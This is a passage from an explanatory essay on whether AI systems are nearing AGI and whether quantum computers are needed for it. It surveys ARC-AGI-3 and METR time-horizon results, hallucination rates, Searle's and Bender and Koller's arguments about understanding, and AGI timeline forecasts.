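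The adapted score counts fully as evidence of what classical computers can do, because saving a model's reasoning takes only ordinary software running on ordinary chips. The standard score matters more for judging whether a system is an AGI. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard setup, which is a reasonable requirement for a general intelligence.

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. A human participant was still much cheaper, at $13 to $18 per game. A run at 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each.

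Smaller teams have also done well. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, using open-source software that can run offline. But entrants build such systems for this one test, so the result is weaker evidence of general ability.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has reached it. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, calls the system impressive but expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

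### Tasks that take people a day or more

Most of these games take a person a few minutes. To find out whether models can handle longer work, METR measures "time horizons". Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, have a model attempt the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) opens with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. It completes about half of the tasks that take a person that long, though it may finish them much sooner.

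Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, and its *February 2026 progress report* explains that it needed longer ones as models improved. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* had found the same rate in early 2026 and predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing budgets, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

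These results cover one kind of work. Epoch AI notes that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing METR's chart as if it showed how soon AI will replace knowledge workers in general.

A 50 per cent success rate is also far from reliable. If a model with a 27-hour horizon were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, it would reach a 99 per cent success rate only on tasks that take a person about 23 minutes or less.

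### Silly mistakes

Dettmers's strict 2020 standard also requires reliability, since under it an AGI can make no "silly" mistakes. Today's models do not meet it.

One silly mistake is to make up an answer instead of admitting ignorance. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with a quiz called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

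The rate is the share of a model's failures that are confident errors, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92 per cent at maximum effort, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found a lower rate of 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. But in November Artificial Analysis measured 59 per cent for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, 2026). The lowest rate listed in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 4 per cent, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

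OpenAI's own hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra looks far better. OpenAI changed it from 4.2 to 2 per cent on launch day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). The figure can be compared with the 51 per cent only if both tests count the same thing.

Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, at 79 per cent. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67. It therefore gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, and more than half of its failures are confident errors. Still, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models had net scores barely above zero when the quiz came out a year earlier. Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowers most scores.

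Ability is uneven in other ways too, though the weak spots keep changing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (March 2026), a survey of research on ARC, contrasted scores above 90 per cent in many subjects of a broad knowledge exam with scores below 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. It cited this as evidence that wide knowledge and reasoning about new problems are separate abilities. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent on the puzzles.

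Mowshowitz finds that the same model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and he reports that most users' reactions were negative. It also scored 41 per cent on a robotics benchmark called Ember-0, up from a previous best of 20, but that still falls well short of Dettmers's newer requirement that an AGI do physical work.

None of these failures points to a need for quantum hardware. The guessing rates run from 4 to 59 per cent among leading models that all use classical chips, so most of the difference must come from how developers train and set up the models. LFM3-1.7B, which has only about 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8 per cent. Saying "I don't know" takes very little computing power. Many tests give no credit for that answer, so developers who train for high scores end up rewarding guesses. On ARC-AGI-3, changing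 the software closed most of the remaining gap.

Dettmers expected more computation to fix silly mistakes, on any kind of machine. Results since 2020 partly support him, because larger models trained for longer make fewer mistakes of many kinds. To argue from a particular mistake that AI needs quantum computers, someone would have to show that avoiding it requires a calculation that quantum computers do much faster. Nobody has shown this for recognising one's own ignorance or guessing what a user meant. A failure that persisted through many generations of models, whatever developers changed, would be a better reason to suspect that the hardware is the problem.

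### Competence and understanding

A critic can accept all these scores and still deny that the machines understand anything. The classic argument is in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who speaks no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He uses the rules to match the characters by shape and choose which characters to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of them. A computer running these rules as a program would do only what he does, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

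A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say there would then be two minds in one head, only one of which understands Chinese. Others suggested giving the program a robot body with cameras. Searle replied that the cameras would only send more symbols into the room.

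The dispute is about whether understanding is something a system does or something more. Turing noted in 1950 that people have no direct evidence of one another's thoughts either, and politely assume that everyone thinks. Searle relies on his own sense that he does not understand Chinese, which is good evidence about him but weaker evidence about a system in which he acts as the processor.

Searle's argument applies equally to a quantum computer. With enough paper, the man in the room could keep a list of amplitudes, update it for every gate, and roll dice to pick the measured result. This would take him impractically long, but the argument doesn't depend on speed. Whether one agrees with Searle that symbol manipulation is not enough for understanding, or thinks the whole system can understand, the same conclusion holds for classical and quantum computers. Pearce would object that real superpositions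 have a physical unity that a list of numbers lacks. If so, the understanding would come from what the machine is made of, and a better score in conversation would not be evidence of it.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the more testable claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They use "form" for the words themselves and "meaning" for the relation between those words and what a speaker intends to communicate.

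In their story, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of their messages, then cuts in and pretends to be one of them. It does well at small talk. But then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it cannot think of a useful answer. When Bender and Koller gave a similar message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, its replies were useless.

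Current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, which counts against the octopus story as a prediction about behaviour. But the octopus had read only one pair's correspondence, while a large language model learns from text that describes bears, sticks and weapons many times. Most leading models also learn from images and from practising tasks, and Bender and Koller did not claim their argument covered such training. They could also say that a good answer does not prove the model understands the meaning.

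Researchers have therefore looked inside models. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model was never given the board or the rules, but the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to fit. So a system trained only on form can build a model of what the form describes. But the moves in Othello fully determine the position, and most of what people talk about can't be worked out as completely from text.

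While playing ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra wrote down its world models in its own shorthand. The notes recorded the player's position and direction, what each control did, and which actions to take next. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit world models, welcomed the notes but said that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

This evidence makes it harder to say that the models merely imitate surface patterns. It would not persuade Searle, who could keep the same notes without knowing what they were about. Bender and Koller's argument concerns the training data, so, like Searle's, it does not depend on the hardware. A quantum computer trained on the same text would still have only that text to learn from.

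### What the timelines assume

AGI forecasts are about competence, and most begin with the supply of ordinary computation. The most detailed early example is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computation training such a system would take with 2020 methods, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

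For the first question she used several comparisons with biology. The cheapest assumes that training takes as much computation as a brain performs while growing up:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds ≈ 10^24 FLOP.

(A billion seconds is about 32 years.) The highest estimate assumes that developers would have to repeat all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution, which she put at about 10^41 FLOP. She gave most weight to the estimates in between, which are based on the number of examples that a neural network about as large as a brain would need. That number depends heavily on how long the system has to act before it gets feedback on whether it did well, which could be a second or a year.

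For the second question, she assumed that the computation a dollar buys would double about every 2.5 years, with the improvement levelling off later in the century. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years. She also expected the budget for the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

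Her hardware assumption has held up well. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen by 30 per cent a year over the long run, which doubles it every 2.6 years. Algorithms improved much faster than she assumed, if Epoch AI is right that the computation needed for a given level of language modelling halves about every eight months. Her lowest estimate was too low, at least for the methods then available, since Grok 4 used about 500 times the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime without transforming the world.

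In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040. She did so partly because she had come to think that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough to set off the transformation, and that developers could train one on fairly short tasks. Neither forecast involved quantum computers, nor did the revision.

Surveys of researchers show how much the definition matters. In October 2023, AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Others were asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and their date was 2116. Occupations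 are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap is a reason not to treat either as precise. The survey also predates all the large language models that Jones and Bergen tested.

People at the leading companies now give much earlier dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote at the end of 2011 that his forecast for human-level AGI had a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. His forecast has changed little since. On 25 November 2026 he gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By this he means a system that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do.

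His co-founder Demis Hassabis uses a stricter definition of AGI, which requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported in October that he expects AGI within two to three years.

OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and it said in September that GPT-6 Astra likely marks the beginning of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Google DeepMind and OpenAI both sell AI, which is a reason to give test results more weight than their executives' dates. Their disagreement about when AGI arrives is also partly about how to define it, since Astra could meet OpenAI's definition and fail Hassabis's.

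None of these forecasts depends on quantum hardware. Legg's and Hassabis's dates leave almost no time for it, because manufacturers promise only 100 to 200 logical qubits within three to five years. In his Nobel lecture in December 2024, Hassabis conjectured that classical learning algorithms can efficiently model any pattern found in nature. Forecasters who extend METR's curve are also projecting the progress of models that run on classical chips. Spiropulu and Neven expect AI to have become "Quantum AI" by 2056, but they do not say that human-level ability has to wait until then. Dettmers did make AGI depend on quantum computers in 2020, but he left that condition out when he returned to the subject in 2025.
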